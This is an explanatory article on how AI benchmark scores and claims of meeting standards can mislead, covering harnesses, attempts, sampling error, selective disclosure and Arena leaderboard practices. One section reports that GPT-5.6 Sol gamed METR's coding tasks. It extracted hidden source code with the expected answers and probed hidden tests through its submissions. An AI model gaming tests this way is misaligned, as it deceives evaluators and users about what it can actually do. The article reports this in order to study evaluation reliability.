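# How AI developers' benchmark results and claims of standards conformance can mislead, and how they are verified

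## What does a developer claim when it publishes a score or says it meets a standard?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model, it normally publishes a table of the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. It also publishes a longer document, called a system card or model card, that reports tests of the model's abilities and safety. A developer may also announce that it has signed a voluntary code or that it meets an outside standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

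Most people who act on these claims cannot repeat the tests behind them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Safety claims also increasingly shape governance and public trust, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Developers have commercial reasons to want good results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the top place on a leaderboard can win customers and help with hiring, and that OpenAI would like a reputation for the best models before a possible stock-market listing in 2027. These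 interests are a reason to ask what the developer measured, though they do not make a score wrong.

### One row of a launch table

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has forty rows of scores. One row lists Astra at 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra and Sol were not given the same test under the same conditions, although a reader would naturally assume that all three models were. It takes some work to establish how each of the two was tested.

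ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so 99.9% does not mean 999 right answers out of 1,000. Some of the games are public. Others form the Semi-Private set, a held-out test set (questions kept secret so that developers cannot have trained a model on them). It is only "semi" private because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the developer's servers. The choice of set matters. Sol has 7.8% in the launch table, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's own software. OpenAI does not name the set in the table's ARC-AGI-3 row, though it labels some other rows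 more fully. For example, the label "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)" specifies the edition, the subset and the scoring rule.

The name "Astra" also doesn't specify how much effort the model spends on reasoning, which users can set. OpenAI states under the table that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", and that it ran its GPT models in a research environment or through its programming interface (API), where outputs may differ slightly from those of ChatGPT. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results at six effort settings. The 99.9% came from the "high" setting, while the top setting, "max", gave 98.6%. Forlini found the 98.6% figure in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch, so the figure may have changed between draft and post only because OpenAI reported a different setting.

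A much larger difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model the tasks, collects its answers and scores them. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. The 99.9% came from a second setup, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Such memory features belong to the scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop that let a model work on a task in many steps, but people often use "harness" for both. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it used its own harness for Astra, but it attaches no such note to Sol's figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

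OpenAI does not give the number of attempts. ARC Prize's general policy is to use a single run without averaging, but that policy also caps a run at $10,000. The Astra runs cost more than that, so they may not have followed the single-run policy either. OpenAI also does not state in the table who ran the test. ARC Prize published the same 99.9% from its own testing on the Semi-Private set, and OpenAI pointed to that result when Forlini asked about the figure.

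Written out in full, the row would read roughly as follows. Astra reached an efficiency score of 99.9% at the best of several effort settings, with OpenAI's memory features switched on and in an unstated number of runs. Sol reached 7.8% without those features. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which reduces its lead from about thirteen times Sol's score to about eight.

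The right harness depends on the question. OpenAI argues that evaluations "rarely measure models in isolation" and that its settings are those of its own products. ARC Prize wants a shared interface so that it can compare models from different companies. *Best Practice* (2026) allows both approaches. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria, according to the guidance, but they may vary prompts and settings to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. On this view, 99.9% fairly measures what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it, but 7.8% does not measure the same thing for Sol, which did not have the same help in that test.

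OpenAI says the score shows that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which in this field means that the test no longer separates the strongest models. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a milestone and reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But it declines to call the model artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world.

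A developer can settle most of these points in a two-sentence footnote. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that its plotted results on Frontier-Bench v0.1, a test that includes software engineering tasks, come from an internal run on a harness called mini-SWE-agent and are means over five attempts per task. It adds that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered whenever a safety filter refused a request, so some of the work behind Opus 5's score may be another model's. For similar reasons, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation Cards* to the usual practice of reporting only a model, a benchmark and a score. Their example is "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", a score that one testing firm reported for a subset of the benchmark, MATH-500.

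### System cards, safety tests and the people who run them

A reader would expect to find the method in the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, the day of the model's release, and covers "pre-deployment evaluations", meaning tests from before the public had access. Much of a system card concerns safety evaluations. Evaluators may test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, or how inclined it is to misbehave when it has the chance. In red-team testing, they attack the system to find weaknesses in its safeguards. In uplift studies, human participants attempt a task with and without the model's help. Many of these tests reverse the usual incentive to score high, because a low score is more reassuring and a developer can get one by eliciting the model's capabilities poorly.

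The developer draws a safety claim from such tests, stating that the model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims (the model achieves a certain percentage on a test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). They give "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" as an example of a safety claim, but by their own rule the number alone is only descriptive. It becomes normative once the developer uses it to justify a release. Anthropic's statement in the Opus 5 card that it had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk" is already normative, because someone has to decide which test results count as "low" risk.

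It matters who did the testing. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a third-party evaluation, an independent body does. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined had results reported by only one party.

Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. ARC Prize accepts and discloses donations from AI companies, but its rules bar donors from influencing tests and require staff with a stake in a company to recuse themselves. OpenAI writes in its launch post that it "independently evaluated" Anthropic's models on a medical benchmark, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI is independent of Anthropic, but as a competitor it has an interest in how Anthropic's models score.

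### Certified, compliant, aligned, signatory

A voluntary standard is a set of requirements or recommendations that no law obliges an organisation to adopt. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for an organisation's policies and procedures but no level of performance for its products. A conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard's requirements, whether through an outside audit or the company's own review.

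A company that calls itself "certified" claims that an independent body has confirmed in writing that it meets the requirements within a stated scope, which might be a single product line. (Accreditation is a further check that this body is competent and impartial enough to certify.) A company that calls itself "compliant" also claims to meet the requirements but doesn't say who checked, so it may have assessed itself. A company that says it is "aligned with" a standard claims only to have used it as a guide, perhaps only in part, and it is hard to say what would prove that claim wrong. The phrase suits documents such as NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing, which offers practices for voluntary adoption.

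A "signatory" has made a promise. Companies have signed, for example, the commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires, among other things, that model evaluations demonstrate validity and reproducibility. A signature establishes that a company promised to meet that requirement, but somebody has to investigate whether its evaluations do. Marketing copy may blur these distinctions, so a reader should look for a named certifier and a stated scope.

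### From measurement to inference

A test shapes a reader's beliefs in four steps: someone takes a measurement, the developer reports a number, the developer describes that number in words, and the reader infers something from the description. A claim can fail at any step, and the Astra launch includes an example of each failure.

A benchmark score can fail to reflect the ability it is meant to measure. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 5.5% on a new test of whether models can exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser, but explains in a footnote that the score is low because of a 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% with similar settings and less interference from limits.

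Errors can also arise between measuring a result and publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that it listed Astra's rate on an internal hallucination benchmark as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. At most one figure can be right for a given set-up, so a customer who visited the page on the first evening may have seen the wrong one.

The description of that number is also a problem. "Hallucination" ordinarily means that a model invents facts. OpenAI refers to a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which concerns a model's misleading statements about its own capabilities, and says that Astra makes them a third as often as Sol. The table's figures of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol fit that ratio, so the row probably measures this narrower kind of error. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on a knowledge benchmark from the testing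 firm Artificial Analysis. Both numbers may well be correct, but a buyer who took 4.2% as the chance of a made-up fact would be badly misled.

Readers draw the inference themselves, and professional readers also make mistakes. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that two harnesses were used. Certification follows the same steps: an auditor examines some procedures, the certificate records a scope, the company advertises itself as certified, and a customer concludes that the product is safe.

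The faults that arise along the way are of five kinds. The examples are invented.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | The statement is contrary to fact. | A developer reports 90% when its model scored 80%. |
| Unsubstantiated | The developer lacks adequate evidence for the statement, which may still turn out to be true. | "Halves the time lawyers spend on research", from a company that has never timed a lawyer. |
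| Selective | The published results are accurate but unrepresentative of all the results obtained. | A developer runs ten benchmarks, leads on three and publishes those three. |
| Not comparable | Numbers side by side come from different conditions. | Model A gets 85% with five tries per question, model B 70% with one. |
| Overstated | The words go further than the evidence. | "Diagnoses like a doctor", on the strength of a multiple-choice exam. |

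Only the first kind requires a wrong statement of fact. The second kind lacks what advertising law calls substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold before it makes a factual claim about a product. The ARC-AGI-3 row belongs under "not comparable", though OpenAI's footnote partly remedies the problem.

None of these faults requires an intention to deceive, since even a false number may be a typing error. The Next Web, which is critical of how the ARC-AGI-3 figure spread, accepts that OpenAI was "not hiding anything". Outsiders can rarely establish intent. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini consulted about the changing scores, spoke of "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions to push the numbers up. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI attributed such late changes to the logistics of a launch, when the model version and the grading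 are often still changing. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Some of the changes raised the scores of Anthropic's models, which fits the innocent explanation better, but others lowered them.

An archived web page can show that a number changed and roughly when, but it is compatible with all three explanations. Testimony from inside a company may not settle the question either. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the scores.

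## How much does a score depend on the way the test is run?

The few percentage points of noise that OpenAI mentioned to Forlini are about right for a multiple-choice exam. On long tasks that a model works through with tools, changing only the scaffold can move a score by ten points or more, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score moved by about 37 points.

### Prompts, temperature and chance

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, is one of the simpler benchmarks to run. Even so, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that four public programs for running it word the instructions differently and use different default temperatures, from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.) When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with several prompts and temperatures,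 average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much across repeated runs with the same settings. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match those of independent runs.

Older models' scores depended more on how the test was run. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7% on the MMLU knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another. The programs differed in their prompts and in how they picked the answer out of the model's text.

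A six-point gap between two models' scores can mean little because of sampling error. A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those its makers could have asked, so a model may score higher or lower by chance, depending on which ones they chose. If it answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical size of this chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from about 74% to 86%, which easily includes a rival's score of 78%. The two-point lead is less certain than either score because both scores contain error. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, twice the lead.

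When both models answer the same questions, an evaluator can estimate the difference between them more precisely by comparing their results question by question. Easy questions that both get right and hard ones that both get wrong then drop out of the comparison. Suppose model A answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and model B 146, a lead of six points. From the totals alone, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. If the models' results differ on only 20 questions, of which A got 16 right and B got 4, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A launch table contains only totals, so its readers can't make this calculation.

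### How many attempts count

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The usual measure is pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the proportion of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 50%. Its pass@4 is about 94%, because the probability that four attempts all fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The increase comes entirely from the extra attempts. A customer who needs the same model to succeed four times in a row would get that result only about 6% of the time.

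Real gains are often smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. OpenAI reports both measures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. OpenAI's table compares the two models at one attempt each, and Astra leads by 32 points. Comparing four attempts for Astra with one for Sol would have increased the lead to 43 points.

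Pass@k is a sensible measure where something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a proof checker or a test that shows whether a program works. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question has no such check. In majority voting, the evaluator runs the model several times and submits its most common answer, without needing to know which answer is right. This raises scores less than pass@k does. On yes-or-no questions that a model gets right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time, whereas pass@5 would be 99%. If the model usually gets such a question wrong, voting makes a wrong answer even more likely.

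### The scaffold

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. In one example, six leading models using the same scaffold scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The best of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. However, many of the paper's examples come from leaderboards and company reports, and a collection of striking gains can't show how large the effect usually is.

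Some controlled comparisons have found much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero. Token use differed far more, with one scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) per solved task as another. The largest gap in success rate was for MiniMax M2.5, which scored 38% in one scaffold and 46% in another, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals of 24–52% and 32–60%. A task-by-task comparison gave an interval of 0 to 18 points for the difference, about half as wide as the separate intervals would imply. (The paper's counts of solved tasks are slightly lower than some of its success rates, so even the eight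 points are approximate.) *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, likewise found a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time.

The most direct evidence against Zhang and colleagues comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), where the model mattered more than the scaffold. Across 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model and scaffold shares are small because the result of a single run depends mostly on the task and on chance. If runs succeed about half the time, these shares correspond to typical differences of about 8 points between models and 3 between scaffolds. A 3-point difference is still enough to swap two neighbours on a leaderboard.

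Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on coding tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of the second range may be due to the difference between the two Opus models. But an unsuitable scaffold can still greatly lower a strong model's score. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks with a scaffold built for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one.

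A developer can't fix this by adding questions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks of this kind and estimated how reliably each ranks what it compares, on a scale from 0 to 1. For rankings of models, their formula is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s)),

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and E the remaining noise, with t tasks and s scaffolds. As t grows, the terms T/t and E/(t × s) shrink towards zero but S/s does not. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. For the models themselves,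 the range was 0.15 to 0.84. Many of the benchmarks had results for only two or three scaffolds, so the lower figures are themselves uncertain. A company buying a packaged coding assistant can thus put more trust in such a leaderboard than one choosing a model to build its own product on.

On a small test, the effect of the scaffold is hard to separate from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench, a customer-service test, by 27 points. But the experiment used only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Another model's score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks, when it was rerun with identical settings and the temperature at 0.

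### Providers, dropped tasks and scoring rules

The same open model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through various providers, kept everything else constant, and found differences for all five. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. Another did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Part of the gap reflects unreliable service, because Epoch AI counted technical errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids in its published scores. The interface an evaluator uses to connect to a model can also affect the score. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a generic one.

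Evaluators sometimes leave problems out of a benchmark, which can change the score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. For example, a model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%. On the full set, it would score 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. Readers can calculate this range only if the developer discloses how many problems it left out.

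Evaluation software rarely shows such gaps. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none displayed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Most dropped these runs, and others counted them as wrong answers. The audit also found 37 cases in which two programs' reporting rules would produce a different success rate, cost or running time from the same evidence. It covered public software, so a developer's internal tools may be better or worse.

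Masters and colleagues isolated the effect of the scoring rule by regrading stored model outputs. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, on a set of machine-learning competitions called MLE-Bench. One definition of success gave a score of 34.2% and another gave 13.3%. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

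METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered an extreme case of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

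Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

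| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the reliable range |

The standard rule makes sense because a user who asks for working software does not want a model that has found the answer key. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The two higher estimates are also far longer than the day-long tasks in the test.

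METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

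### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

In July, after Sol did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had tested the memory features behind Astra's 99.9%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With the memory features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol would presumably have scored higher on the Semi-Private games as well.

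ARC Prize ran Astra on the Semi-Private games at every effort level, both without these features (the Standard harness) and with them (the Provider Adapter harness):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

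The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% takes the best result from each column, but the first was run at "max" effort and the second at "high". With effort held the same, the harness added 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Effort made a large difference without the memory features and almost none with them. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

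Special software could in principle give the model the solution. The Decoder describes work by ARC Prize and Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's human designers had evidently supplied much of the strategy. Astra's two settings, by contrast, are general features that any customer can switch on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made this distinction in response to OpenAI's July result. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

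### Using a developer's own settings

OpenAI defended such settings for ARC-AGI-3 on the grounds that customers use them. A shared scaffold also isn't neutral, since it may happen to suit one company's model better than another's. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. It warns that customising the software for each model risks tuning it to the test.

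The argument works only if customers can get the configuration. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% it briefly listed for Sol on its test of recent browser flaws came from a reasoning level it does not sell. A developer that reports its own settings has to say whether customers can buy them and at what price. It also has to identify the model version and effort level, the scaffold with its prompts and tools, and any limits on time, turns or tokens. It has to report the number of attempts and the rule for combining them, the number of tasks that failed to run, how cheating was handled, and some measure of uncertainty. If the table includes rivals, readers need the same details for each rival, and preferably a second row in which every model used the same scaffold.

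Masters and colleagues go further, proposing that evaluators publish the record of every run and note anything withheld for privacy or licensing reasons. Other researchers could then apply a different scoring rule without paying to run the model again.

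## How does choosing which results to publish raise a score?

A developer can disclose every setting behind a score and still mislead readers by leaving out its other scores, a practice called selective disclosure. The developer can choose which versions of its model, which benchmarks and which rivals to include, and how to draw the chart.

### The best of 27 variants

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model, trained with slightly different data or settings. Suppose it tests k versions with the same true ability and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true level plus some luck, so the highest score belongs to the version with the best luck. If the luck is normally distributed with standard error σ, the published score will exceed the true level on average by σ times the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws.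 That expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 2 points, publishing the best of 27 equally able versions raises the score by about 4 points on average.

In practice the variants' luck isn't independent. They share a base model and answer the same questions, so they tend to fail on the same ones. The score of variant v can be written as

score = μ + σ(√ρ · F + √(1 − ρ) · εᵥ),

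where μ is the true level, F is luck that all the variants share, εᵥ is luck peculiar to variant v, and ρ is the correlation between any two variants' scores. F and εᵥ have mean 0 and variance 1. Since F is the same for every variant, choosing among them can't exploit it. Only the last term differs, so the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.56 the factor is √0.44, or 0.66, and the gain from 27 variants falls from 2.0 standard errors to about 1.3.

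| Variants tested | Gain in points, independent scores | Gain in points, correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

(The standard error of each score is 2 points.)

Choosing the best of ten variants gives about three-quarters of the gain from choosing the best of 27. A gain of three or four points is enough to decide a close ranking. If an equally good rival submits one model and all the scores are independent, the best of 27 will beat it 27 times out of 28, because each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

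Real variants also differ in ability, so selecting the best scorer does find a better model. Suppose the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the standard error. The best of 27 will then score about 5.7 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck and will disappear, on average, if someone tests the winner again on new questions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

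Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. (Its operator was later called LMArena and is now called Arena.) A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores by estimating each model's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against it, and a 10-point lead to about 51%.

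*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that some providers had tested many unnamed variants at once, with no obligation to publish the scores. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. Meta's total was 43 with Arena's separate vision leaderboard included. The startup Reka had one private variant, and academic laboratories had none.

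Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they tested the effect of multiple submissions themselves. Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

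LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The usual benefit is smaller than 17 points, however. The intervals of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of roughly 10, so publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores would add about 6 points on average.

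The two sides disagree more sharply about the effect of testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

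Much of this disagreement is probably about which gains to count. The simulation allows variants to differ in true strength, so part of its gain comes from finding a model that voters prefer. LMArena's estimate seems to include only luck. The best of 50 equally strong variants gains an average of 2.25 standard errors by luck, so an 11-point gain would imply a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. New votes remove that luck if the model stays the same, but they don't remove the advantage of tuning a model to voters' tastes. LMArena welcomes such tuning, and The Decoder quotes its view that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

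Testing on Arena also gives companies data, because a company that serves its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 models without giving notice, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

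Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by training models with different amounts of them. Raising the data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on Arena itself. The paper reports a 98.6% correlation between rankings on ArenaHard and Arena, but this may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

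LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says its policy, public since March 2024, lets any provider submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. It adds that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for xAI or OpenAI, though Cohere had submitted some of them for the experiment. Simon Willison, a software developer, argues in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that LMArena's first replies did not address the problem of choosing the best of many private scores. He asks for a footnote beside each leading model with the number of variants tested and their scores.

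Arena has since tightened its rules but has not adopted that proposal. The September 2025 policy of LMArena (2025) treats the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release, and provides for a public list of retired models. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed a developer to launch a model on the site before its general release, but only with written confirmation that the tested and released models were identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. The policy had also dropped a rule that favoured high-scoring models when selecting models to compare, and publicly available models now typically have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants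 anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating has stabilised.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promotes the Maverick model's performance relative to its cost and cites an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Maverick that Meta released for download was a different model.

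LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version, which LMArena tested afterwards, ranked 32nd on April 12. The thirty-place gap may overstate the difference between the two versions, since The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal.

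Meta had disclosed the substitution, but not clearly. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to please human voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it tests many versions. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the Arena results "fake" because Meta had not released the model that produced them. But VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that he found the released model "quite smart".

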